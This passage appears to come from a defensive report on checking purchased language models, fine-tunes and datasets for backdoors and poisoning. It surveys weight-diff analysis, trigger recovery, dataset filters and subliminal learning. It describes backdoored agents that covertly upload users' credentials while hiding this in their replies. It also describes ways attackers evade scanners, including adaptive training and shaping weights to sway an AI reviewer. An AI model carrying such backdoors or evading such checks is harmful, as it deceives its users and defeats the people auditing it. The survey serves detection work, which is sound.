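A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate, for example, whether the model is about to misbehave. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that probes could detect when the Sleeper Agents models switched to their hidden behaviour. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, these probes needed only generic pairs of contrasting examples. But a probe can only assess the prompt the model is processing, and Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a defender is unlikely to have prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting it before purchase.

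A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) applied this method to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. In the larger model, some individual features distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other text almost perfectly.

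Many of these features were good indicators of the backdoor, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Earlier work on the same models found that ordinary language probes missed the part of the activations that carried the trigger's signal. All of this work required knowing the trigger, since the researchers found the features by comparing prompts with and without it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a problem closer to the one a buyer faces. They assumed that the defender knew the payload but not the trigger, and that the trigger was a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028. Their methods, which used sparse autoencoders to interpret the results, recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

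### What each method assumes

Of the two 2026 scanners, Microsoft's is better suited to triggers that are fixed phrases the model has memorised, and activation matching is better suited to topics or situations with many related prompts. Both may miss a backdoor that an attacker plants by editing a few neurons and triggers with an arbitrary string, because the model has no poisoned examples to leak and the trigger has no related prompts.

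| Method | What the buyer needs besides the weights | Clean reference model | Triggers it suits best | What an informed attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Many similar models, labelled clean or sabotaged | Helpful | Any that leave a clear mark on the weights of a small model | Alter the weights to avoid the expected pattern |
| Trigger inversion | A manageable set of inputs and wrong answers to search | Not required | A compact patch or a short phrase | Use an abstract idea or a change to the whole input |
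| Microsoft's scanner | A test that recognises the payload | Not required | A fixed phrase the model has memorised | Train the model to ignore partial triggers |
| Activation matching | Ordinary prompts for training and a broad set for testing | Essential, and preferably closely related | A topic or situation | Penalise unusual activations while planting the backdoor |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Usually prompts that activate the backdoor, or knowledge of the payload | Not required | One that the buyer can already activate or describe | Little tested |

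An attacker can also run a published scanner on its own model before releasing it. If the scanner flags the model, the attacker can retrain it and try again, as TrojAI's teams could keep resubmitting their software. The buyer then sees only the version that passed. The buyer can make this harder by keeping its choice of scanner and test prompts secret. This helps particularly with activation matching, because the buyer can write prompts about its own business that the attacker has never seen.

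## How can a fine-tuned model be checked against the original?

A buyer who has both a fine-tune and the exact base model behind it can subtract one set of weights from the other. If W is one of the tables of numbers that make up a model, the change to that table is:

ΔW = W(fine-tune) − W(base)

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights gives ΔW, which contains every change the fine-tuner made and nothing that was already in the base model. The buyer can then ask whether the change does more than the fine-tuner was supposed to do, which is a much narrower question than whether anything in billions of weights looks wrong. With an adapter, the buyer can skip the subtraction because the added weights are the change.

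The base model has to be trustworthy, the right version, and in the right number format. Quantising a model slightly changes nearly all its weights, and those changes could hide a small malicious one.

### Why the size of the change proves little

A very small change can create a backdoor. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) describes Neural Sentinel, an attempt to plant backdoors in 18 models by directly editing their weights. The models ranged from 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. In Phi-2, which has 2.78 billion parameters, changing about 5,600 of them (roughly 0.0002 per cent) made the model write "PWNED" in response to a trigger. Finding the edit took less than six minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token always matched the original's. The attack produced the full payload in eight of the 18 models in the main set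 of runs, and in three more when Tanveer allowed larger edits or changed the trigger.

Subtracting the original model's weights from the edited model's made the Phi-2 edit obvious. Tanveer measured how much each row of weights had changed and flagged any row whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average. In Phi-2, the row that changed most was 226 standard deviations above the average.

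But the same rule also flagged a harmless fine-tune. Tanveer compared this fine-tune of a Llama model with one that had learned a backdoor from poisoned data. Their most extreme rows were 14.1 and 14.6 standard deviations above average, and both had changes in 196 tables of weights. The rule can show that somebody altered a model, but buyers of a fine-tune already know it was altered.

Tanveer also built a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence and can work without the base model. On 22 test models, it labelled four of the five sabotaged ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A buyer would have had to investigate every clean model by hand, even though Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on some of these models.

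Comparing a suspect model with an honest fine-tune helps show whether its difference from the original is unusually large. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to steal credentials once the system date reached 2026. On at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, the agents ran the command the user wanted and added another that uploaded the credentials to the attacker's storage. Their replies almost never mentioned the upload.

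The researchers then trained a benign model of each size with the same recipe, on the same conversations without the poisoned copies. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far each model had drifted from its base. This is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers, here the weights in one of the model's matrices before and after training. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table shows each model's highest value.

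| Base model | Drift of benign fine-tune | Drift of poisoned fine-tune | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned models drifted further than benign models of the same size, but the benign 8-billion-parameter model drifted about four times as far as the poisoned smaller one. No fixed threshold would have separated the two groups, so the buyer has to repeat the vendor's training on similar but clean data, with the right settings. A vendor can misstate how it trained the model, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how much error in that information their audit could tolerate. They also trained only one benign model of each size, so it is unclear how much two benign runs would differ.

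Benchmark scores didn't help identify the poisoned models. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of their base model. The smaller poisoned models lost about six points, but the benign model of that size lost seven, so fine-tuning itself probably caused the drop. Tests of truthfulness, bias and safety didn't reliably separate poisoned models from benign ones either.

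### Turning the change into words

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to work out what a fine-tuning change does, rather than how big it is. Suppose a company pays a supplier to fine-tune a small model so that it writes better code for web requests. The company trusts the base model and has a brief of a few sentences describing what the supplier should change.

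In Bulut's main experiment, the supplier's model has a backdoor. When the prompt contains a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial", code that should contact billing.northwind.test contacts billing.northwind.invalid instead. In a real attack, the attacker would own the new address and could collect whatever the code sent.

A script reduces the difference between the two models' weights to one page of words. A language model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, it compares its internal state after the last layer with all these vectors, and a closer match makes a token more likely. The script compares the change in the weights with the same vectors.

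It starts with the 115 distinct tokens in the correct answers to six sample tasks. For each token a, it puts the token's vector, eₐ, through the last processing block of the base model, f₀, and of the fine-tune, f₁. It subtracts the outputs and compares the result with the vector eₖ of every token k in the vocabulary. Leaving out some rescaling, the calculation is:

score(a, k) = eₖ · [f₁(eₐ) − f₀(eₐ)]

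A high score means that the fine-tuning pushes the model towards k when it has just read a or is about to write a. The script lists the five highest-scoring tokens for each a and compares them with the results for 22 clean fine-tunes that Bulut trained for reference. In one backdoored model, the fine-tuning promoted "invalid" for "test", which none of the clean fine-tunes did. The web addresses in the sample tasks end in ".test", which suggests that the backdoor changes that ending to ".invalid".

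The page has 40 rows of this kind. Another 40 cover all the layers less precisely and list words that lie along the main directions in which the weights moved. Most rows contain only punctuation and fragments of code that ordinary fine-tuning also affects. The script never runs a prompt through either model. The page can reveal the payload but not the trigger.

The size of a score is a poor guide here too, so a reviewer has to recognize the backdoor from the word itself. The "invalid" row scored 9.9 on Bulut's measure of how unusual a row is, while the top rows of the clean fine-tunes scored between 5.8 and 14.2.

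### Comparing the page with the brief

Bulut gave each page to GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, along with the brief and the six sample tasks. The brief was to improve web-request code without changing where requests go. GPT-6 Astra listed up to three changes and estimated the probability that the fine-tune did something relevant to security that the brief didn't cover. Bulut counted a fine-tune as flagged if that probability was above 50 per cent.

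The estimate for one backdoored model was 93 per cent. After Bulut rewrote the brief to allow a move to ".invalid" addresses, the estimate for the same page fell to 5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models under the original brief, but only one under the rewritten brief. A company might really be moving its servers to a new domain, and a reviewer can't tell from the weights alone whether it asked for the change. A vague brief, such as "improve the model's coding", would give the reviewer little to compare the page with.

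The table shows how many models GPT-6 Astra flagged. All the models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, which has only 270 million parameters. In a full fine-tune, the supplier retrains all the model's layers. The last column gives results for a different page, which a script generated by running both models.

| Type of model | Flagged from the weights | Flagged after running both models |
|---|---|---|
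| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

GPT-6 Astra correctly described the redirection in all 40 backdoored fine-tunes that it flagged from the weights. Its false-positive rate was 2.2 per cent, and the true rate is probably below 4.1 per cent. For a buyer, the chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common sabotage is. GPT-6 Astra caught 15 of 16 models when poisoned examples made up 22 per cent of the fine-tuning data, but only 11 of 16 when they made up 4 per cent.

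The information on the page seems to account for most of the detections. A simple script looking for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, but wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Bulut could not show that GPT-6 Astra was better overall than the script. A smaller open-weight model that read the same pages flagged nothing.

The method did much worse on backdoors it wasn't designed for. It caught 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a different new ending, ".localhost", and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain. It caught only 6 of 15 models that added an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address. The last result is worrying because a person reading the code could easily miss such a change too.

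Another language model proposed more backdoors, including an error check that no longer checked anything. This backdoor is the study's closest match to Larkfield's missing permission check, and GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the eight models that had it. A check that is left out entirely may be even harder to detect, because the page lists words that the fine-tuning promotes, and an omission may not promote any distinctive word.

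### Running both models on the same tasks

The less compute-intensive check in the table's last column also needs the base model, but it compares the two models' predictions. Each model processes the six sample tasks with their correct answers, for 12 short runs in all. A script records every point where the fine-tuned model makes some token at least twice as likely as the base model does, and GPT-6 Astra compares the resulting page with the brief.

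The check works even though none of the sample tasks contains the trigger, because the poisoned training slightly changes the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. Where the correct answer continues with "test", a backdoored model would still write "test", but it gives "invalid" a higher probability than the base model does.

On full fine-tunes, the advantage over reading the weights (46 against 40) could be chance. On adapters, the advantage was very large, but partly because of how the weight page was designed. Bulut's adapters changed only the model's attention layers, so the last processing block stayed the same and the more informative half of the page was empty.

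Pallakonda and colleagues found a similar leak by making their agents choose words more randomly. At a high randomness setting, the poisoned agents issued the credential-stealing command on 2 to 4 per cent of requests without the trigger, while the benign agents never did so in 12,000 trials. The researchers knew which command to look for, whereas a buyer would need a tool that recognises suspicious commands in general. The researchers built such a tool for monitoring agents in use. It caught every instance of this payload and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate commands, but they did not test it on other payloads.

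### Checking adapters

Other researchers have had more success than Bulut in detecting backdoors from adapters' weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports 97 per cent accuracy and a false-positive rate below 2 per cent on 500 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The method uses statistics such as whether the adapter's change to the model's weights is concentrated in a few directions.

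That accuracy figure makes the method look a little better than it is, because 400 of the 500 adapters were clean and calling every adapter clean would have scored 80 per cent. If the figure covers all 500, the method missed roughly one poisoned adapter in ten. Performance may also depend on the size of the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites another detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

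CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* presents a two-stage check for use before an adapter is deployed. According to Bulut, it first translates the directions of the weight change into words, much as the one-page summary does. If the result looks suspicious, it searches for a trigger by running the model and examining its next-token probabilities. This reserves the slower search for the few adapters that seem to need it, but adapters that pass the first stage are never searched for a trigger.

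A suspicious adapter is easy to remove if it arrives as a separate file. If someone merged it into the base model before publishing, the buyer has to recover the change by subtracting the original model's weights from the merged model's.

### Recovering the trigger

Khilar's own method looks for the trigger rather than the payload. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular word, the layers that process the word early on should have changed in a way that affects that word unusually strongly. Khilar takes the base model's internal representation of each token, xₖ, multiplies it by the weight change and measures the length of the result:

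σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

On its own, this ranking is almost useless. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base ranked the vocabulary in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78, because the base model's structure makes some tokens score highly whatever the training. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the scores it usually gets in clean fine-tunes, where μ(k) is the average and s(k) the standard deviation:

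z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method scans several early layers and reports the word with the highest z. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two models with about 360 million parameters. A buyer who can't repair the model can still delete the recovered word from prompts, which cut the average attack success rate from 100 to 5 per cent in an earlier test of six backdoors.

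This method seems well suited to finding triggers that are rare names, like "Larkfield". It could not have reported a date like the "2026" that triggered the credential theft, because it ignores candidates that aren't made of letters. A topic with no fixed wording would probably be hard to find too, though Khilar didn't test one.

An adaptive attacker can defeat the method. When Khilar trained models to escape detection, the method failed to name the trigger for either of two backdoors in one test and for any of the 16 models in another. Most of these backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt, so escaping detection did little to weaken the attack. In the test with two backdoors, the trigger still ranked first in some part of each model, but other words scored higher overall. A longer list of candidates might catch the trigger but would also produce more false alarms, which Khilar did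 not measure.

### What could work on large commercial models?

Subtracting the original weights from those of a fine-tuned large open-weight model is simple arithmetic. Producing enough clean fine-tunes for reference is harder. Bulut used 52 and Khilar at least six, all of very small models. Bulut could train and check more than 1,500 models in 38.5 hours on one workstation, which would be infeasible with a model hundreds of times larger. The reference models also need to resemble the suspect model. Khilar's detector initially raised false alarms on two clean models because their training had changed the weights more slowly, so it needed a correction for the overall size of the change.

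Running both models on the buyer's own tasks is more promising because it takes little computing and doesn't depend on which layers the supplier trained. But like other tests, it may miss a backdoor that affects only unusual tasks. Buyers of larger models will probably also need a precise brief, because a model's weights can't show what the buyer ordered, whatever the model's size.

The detection rates may not hold for larger models. Bulut repeated a small part of the experiment on a model with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. That is encouraging, but the adapter detector that Khilar cites did well on models of a similar size and poorly at 7 billion parameters. TrojAI's teams also found that weight analysis got worse as models grew.

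Bulut describes one study of larger models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect each model's weights and run it. In 114 of the models, somebody had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 per cent of these and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 per cent. Of the 103 unedited models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. But GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it did not clear them.

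The fine-tunes in these experiments were also unusually easy to study because they covered few tasks. Bulut's models learned to write web requests and general code, and Khilar's answered questions about capital cities. A commercial fine-tune may change how a model handles hundreds of tasks, so a reviewer would have far more harmless changes to sort through. The experiments also used a lot of poisoned data, at least 4 per cent of the training data in Bulut's study and 12.5 per cent in Khilar's. Boisvert and colleagues had planted a reliable backdoor in a web agent with about 1 per cent.

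Most of the studies also include no test against an attacker who tries to evade detection. Khilar ran one, and the attacker evaded detection. Bulut did not, but points out a further risk of using a language model as the reviewer. The supplier controls the weights, which the script turns into text for the reviewer to read, so a supplier might be able to shape the weights to influence the verdict.

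## How can a purchased dataset be checked for poison?

A buyer can read the examples in a dataset, unlike a model's weights, and simple searches will find a lot of crude poison before training starts. The buyer has to establish that the data is what the supplier reviewed and that it is harmless. Cryptographic checks can show whether a file has changed, but nothing can prove that the data is harmless, partly because some poison leaves no visible sign in any single example.

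### Has the data changed since the review?

As with a model, the buyer can use a hash to check whether the dataset has changed since the supplier reviewed it. If the supplier computes the hash when it finishes its review, the buyer can compute it again on delivery and compare the two. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one letter of a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An AI SBOM, a machine-readable list of the parts of an AI product, can include the hash. The buyer should get the supplier's hash separately from the dataset, because anyone who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the hash beside it.

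Hashes are harder to use when the dataset is a list of web links. Publishers often release image collections this way because distributing the images themselves would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each buyer then downloads the images from the original websites, some of which may have changed owners since the publisher made the list.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that for $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. New datasets were vulnerable too, since on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000.

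The researchers bought a few such domains and, in six months, counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a picture of the attacker's choice 60 per cent of the time. They had picked images whose captions suited the attack, but an attacker could buy control of about 40,000 images for $60. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

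Wikipedia had a different weakness. Its regular snapshots, which many developers train on, copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could estimate when an article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour, and edit it just beforehand. Editors might soon undo the change, but the snapshot would keep it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles this way. A hash would not help the buyer, because the official snapshot itself would contain the poison.

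A later version of the paper reports that six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images, and that a popular download tool can check them. But three newer datasets were released without hashes. Carlini and colleagues also suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or wait a day for editors to catch vandalism before releasing a snapshot. They report telling Wikipedia about this, but don't say whether it changed its procedure.

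A buyer that rejects every image with a mismatched hash can also lose most of the data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites often resize or re-encode images for innocent reasons, which changes their hashes. A buyer can avoid this problem if the supplier provides the image files.

### Searching for suspicious examples

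Searches for repeated text and rare phrases can catch poison that uses the same odd trigger many times. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that compares word frequencies in a suspect dataset with those in a reference dataset. The filter caught every example containing the trigger "BadMagick", with no false alarms. A trigger that was an ordinary word or a topic would stand out much less. But the bank can search for "Larkfield" and read every example that mentions it, however common or rare the name is.

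A search for near-duplicates might also have exposed some of the poison that Boisvert and colleagues made for their web agent. They copied clean examples, added a hidden trigger to each copy and changed the agent's next action, but left the originals in the dataset. A buyer could look for pairs of almost identical examples with different actions and read them, though an attacker could avoid leaving such pairs by deleting the originals.

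A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds hard to predict. It would probably catch the gibberish in the 250-document study, but it does not work against fluent poison. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones, so a filter set to remove the highest-perplexity answers would have removed clean ones first.

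A buyer can use activation clustering to look for poison by its effect on a model. The buyer trains a model on the suspect data, runs each example through it and records the activations in the last hidden layer. Software then sorts the examples into two groups by their activations. If the trigger makes the model reach its answers in a different way, the poisoned examples may end up together in the smaller group.

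Spectral signatures use the same activations, but look for a shared shift in one direction. If R(xᵢ) is the list of activations for example i, R̄ is the average over the dataset, and v is the direction in which the examples vary most, then:

score(i) = [v · (R(xᵢ) − R̄)]²

The buyer removes the examples with the highest scores. This works if the trigger shifts the poisoned examples enough to account for much of the variation in the dataset. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that the method often removed every poisoned example from image data.

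Later tests were much less encouraging. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports results on a standard set of small photographs with 10 per cent of the images poisoned. Clustering caught none of the poisoned images, and spectral signatures had an AUC of 0.545, barely better than guessing.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested both methods on poison with no explicit trigger. The poisoned examples kept their original task descriptions but replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job. In tests on three small code models, neither method could separate the poisoned examples from clean ones. Improta also used Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns. Semgrep missed some of the poison and flagged some clean code, but it needs no trained model and can point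 to a specific flaw, so it is still worth running on purchased code.

### Asking a language model to review the data

Boisvert and colleagues gave their poisoned agent traces to four models designed to spot harmful content. They had added the poison directly to some datasets, while in others a teacher model had produced it after following instructions hidden in a web page or tool. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate, as percentages.

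| Reviewing model | Added directly, WebArena | Added directly, τ-Bench | Hidden instructions, WebArena | Hidden instructions, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

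When the researchers added the poison directly, every reviewer caught less than 8 per cent of it. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean τ-Bench data, because customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. Agents also send data to servers as part of their normal work, so a reviewer can recognise the theft only by working out that the task didn't require sending the data.

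AprielGuard did much better on the WebArena traces with hidden instructions, which contained an explicit order for it to detect. It would still have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples in the dataset. On τ-Bench, the reviewer with the highest detection rate would have left 158 of 200. In the direct poisoning experiments, even smaller numbers of poisoned examples had an effect.

These reviewers were looking for harmful content in general. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* recommends giving the reviewer specific rules for each task, such as a list of approved software libraries. A buyer of coding data could require a permission check in every function that displays an account. A reviewer applying that rule might flag the Larkfield examples without knowing that "Larkfield" was the trigger. But the buyer would have to think of the rule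 first, and a person would still have to examine what the reviewer flagged.

### Poison that no single example reveals

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, in which Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it produce data that did not mention them, such as sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a "student" model on this data, it came to prefer owls too. Reading the numbers would not have revealed the preference, because no individual sequence had anything to do with owls.

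The effect was strong when the teacher and student came from the same base model. The teacher's preference slightly changes the probabilities of everything it writes, including digits. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to imitate those digits, its weights tend to move towards the teacher's, and it picks up some of the preference. Cloud and colleagues proved that a single, sufficiently small training step tends to move the student's weights this way whatever the data is about. A model with different starting weights generally needs different changes to imitate the same digits.

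More recent experiments show that subliminal learning is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model, though it can occur without one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A student from the same Qwen model then named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, against a few per cent for a Llama student. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found a similar gap in small models. Among students whose preference exceeded that of every control, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when the teacher was the same model, and 0.8 points when the two models had different starting weights and were pretrained on data in a different order.

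Ordinary language can carry a trait between unrelated models much more effectively. Draganov and colleagues used short answers to everyday questions, written by a Gemma model that favoured one subject, such as Ronald Reagan. They filtered out visible references to the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Word-frequency filters caught 4 to 5 per cent of these examples, about the same as their false-positive rate on clean data. A language model given the subject and an exact description of the attack caught at most 5.8 per cent.

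Removing the flagged examples made little difference. Asked to name a favourite, GPT-4.1 chose Reagan 80 per cent of the time after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data, 64 per cent after the informed reviewer screened it, and 60 per cent after another model rewrote every answer. Clustering and spectral signatures also failed. But every example in these datasets was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of examples, so a buyer who mixed a small purchase into a large, unrelated dataset would probably face less risk from this attack.

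The hidden trait can also be a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5 per cent of such prompts, and never on prompts with male names. That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which a purchased dataset would not usually include. In another version, the researchers trained on only the numbers themselves, using 4.5 million sequences.

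If the buyer already knows about an unwanted trait, it can try to trace the trait back to the examples responsible. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that estimate how much each example pushed the model towards a behaviour. For one Qwen model, the best method was good at finding the examples behind a preference for dogs, but less good at finding those behind a preference for elephants. For a larger Olmo model, the methods hardly worked when ranking whole examples, except for dogs.

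### Data from contractors and other companies' models

Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues warn that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, though they note that there is less research on how hard this would be in practice than on how hard it is to poison web data. One worker could easily write 100 examples. A buyer can ask the supplier to record who wrote each example, then give some tasks to several workers and compare their answers. These checks are most useful against a single malicious worker, since a dishonest supplier could falsify the records.

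A dataset can mislead a model even when every example in it is genuine. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes training models on pairs of better and worse answers chosen from an existing collection for their hidden influence. The trained models showed more flattery or harmful behaviour, even when a different model had guided the selection. A supplier could therefore bias a buyer's model by choosing which genuine answers to deliver. The same paper presents SALVE, a method that recovers a description of the hidden trait from the data. If the supplier has selected a subset, the buyer could also ask for a random sample of the full collection for comparison.

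Contractors may use a language model to write some of their answers, and many datasets are generated entirely by one. The buyer should ask which model and version produced the data. Subliminal learning is a greater risk if the buyer trains a model with the same base. Using a generator from another family reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, as the Reagan experiment shows. Rewriting the data is not a reliable remedy either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference for dolphins passed through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, increasing by about 19 percentage points. The paper suggests testing the generating model directly, since a trait may be easier to find there than in its output.

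Passing data through several models has mixed effects. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven subliminal traits over successive generations and found that they usually faded or held steady. But *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* found that a visible bias introduced by poison grew. For example, insecure coding habits, such as using unverified libraries, appeared in up to 75.8 per cent of the teacher model's answers and up to 89 per cent of the student's.

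### Training a test model

To look for effects that screening missed, a buyer can fine-tune one copy of a small model on the purchased data and another on a trusted dataset of about the same size that covers similar tasks. The buyer should use identical settings for both runs and repeat each a few times to learn how much the results vary by chance. The buyer then gives the models the same prompts and investigates any consistent difference that the intended training doesn't explain. If possible, the small model should share a base with the one the buyer will use, because a different base might not pick up a subliminal trait.

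Direct questioning can work well for traits that are always present. Draganov and colleagues asked models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had another model judge the answers. It flagged a problem in 100 per cent of tests on models with a pro-Reagan bias that needed no trigger, but also in 30 per cent of tests on clean models, so the buyer needs a trusted model for comparison. Direct questioning did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger. The buyer should therefore add prompts containing its own name, its customers' names and other likely triggers. It can also compare the models' weights and next-token probabilities, as it would when checking a fine-tune.

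Training a test model on the purchased data alone can fail to reveal poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, told to answer only in German, had written the lists in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German on 72 per cent of prompts mentioning Michael, but never on prompts without his name.

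Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data helps the model link German with the name "Michael". In the poisoned lists, the name and the task of writing numbers always occur together, so the model has little reason to link German with the name rather than the task. In the clean lists, the task occurs without German, so the model links German with the name instead. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. A buyer should therefore test the purchased data both alone and mixed with the other data it plans to use.

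Some newer tools can help identify a hidden trait without a list of suspected traits. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts a dataset's unintended effects from a model's activations before any training on that data, though it can't identify which examples are responsible. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student model they tested from that model's weights alone.

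Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, suits a buyer with several datasets from the same generating model. The buyer fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records the change in its weights, Δⱼ. The trait should appear in all of these changes to a similar degree, while the skills needed for each task vary. The method estimates the direction of the trait, û, as:

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ plays down directions that vary a lot, leaving what the datasets have in common. The buyer then exaggerates this direction in a model and reads the model's answers. In the experiments, models began to mention the hidden favourite animal even when asked unrelated questions. The calculation always produces a direction, whether or not there is a hidden trait, and Egan and colleagues did not test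 it on backdoors.

The buyer can still miss a backdoor in a test model by never trying its trigger or by not recognising its payload. The test model may also be too small to learn the backdoor reliably. Boisvert and colleagues' smallest agent learned its backdoor much less reliably than the larger ones, and some backdoors might not appear in a small model at all. If the trusted dataset came from the same contractor or generating model as the purchased one, the copies of the test model trained on each could learn the same hidden behaviour, and comparing them would not reveal it.

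## What do bills of materials, signatures and training records prove?

Neither testing nor scanning can rule out a backdoor, so buyers also ask vendors for records of what went into a model. A bill of materials lists a product's components. A signature shows who released a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. A training record describes how the developer produced the model. These records can expose a swapped file and help a buyer trace a poisoned dataset, but a model can contain a backdoor even if all of them are accurate.

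### Bills of materials for ordinary software

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, including the components inside those components. Suppose Larkfield runs 400 programs, and researchers announce a serious flaw in version 2.3 of a free library that reads image files. Few people at the bank have heard of the library, but the bank can search its SBOMs to find which programs contain that version. If the SBOMs are complete, the bank can also conclude that the flaw doesn't affect its other programs.

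The search works only if everyone identifies components in the same way. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in July 2026 with agencies from 13 other countries, asks for each component's producer, name, version, identifiers, hash, licence and dependencies. If any of these is missing, the SBOM should state whether its author doesn't know it or is withholding it. A model buyer would want to know which, because not knowing where the data came from is a different problem from refusing to disclose it.

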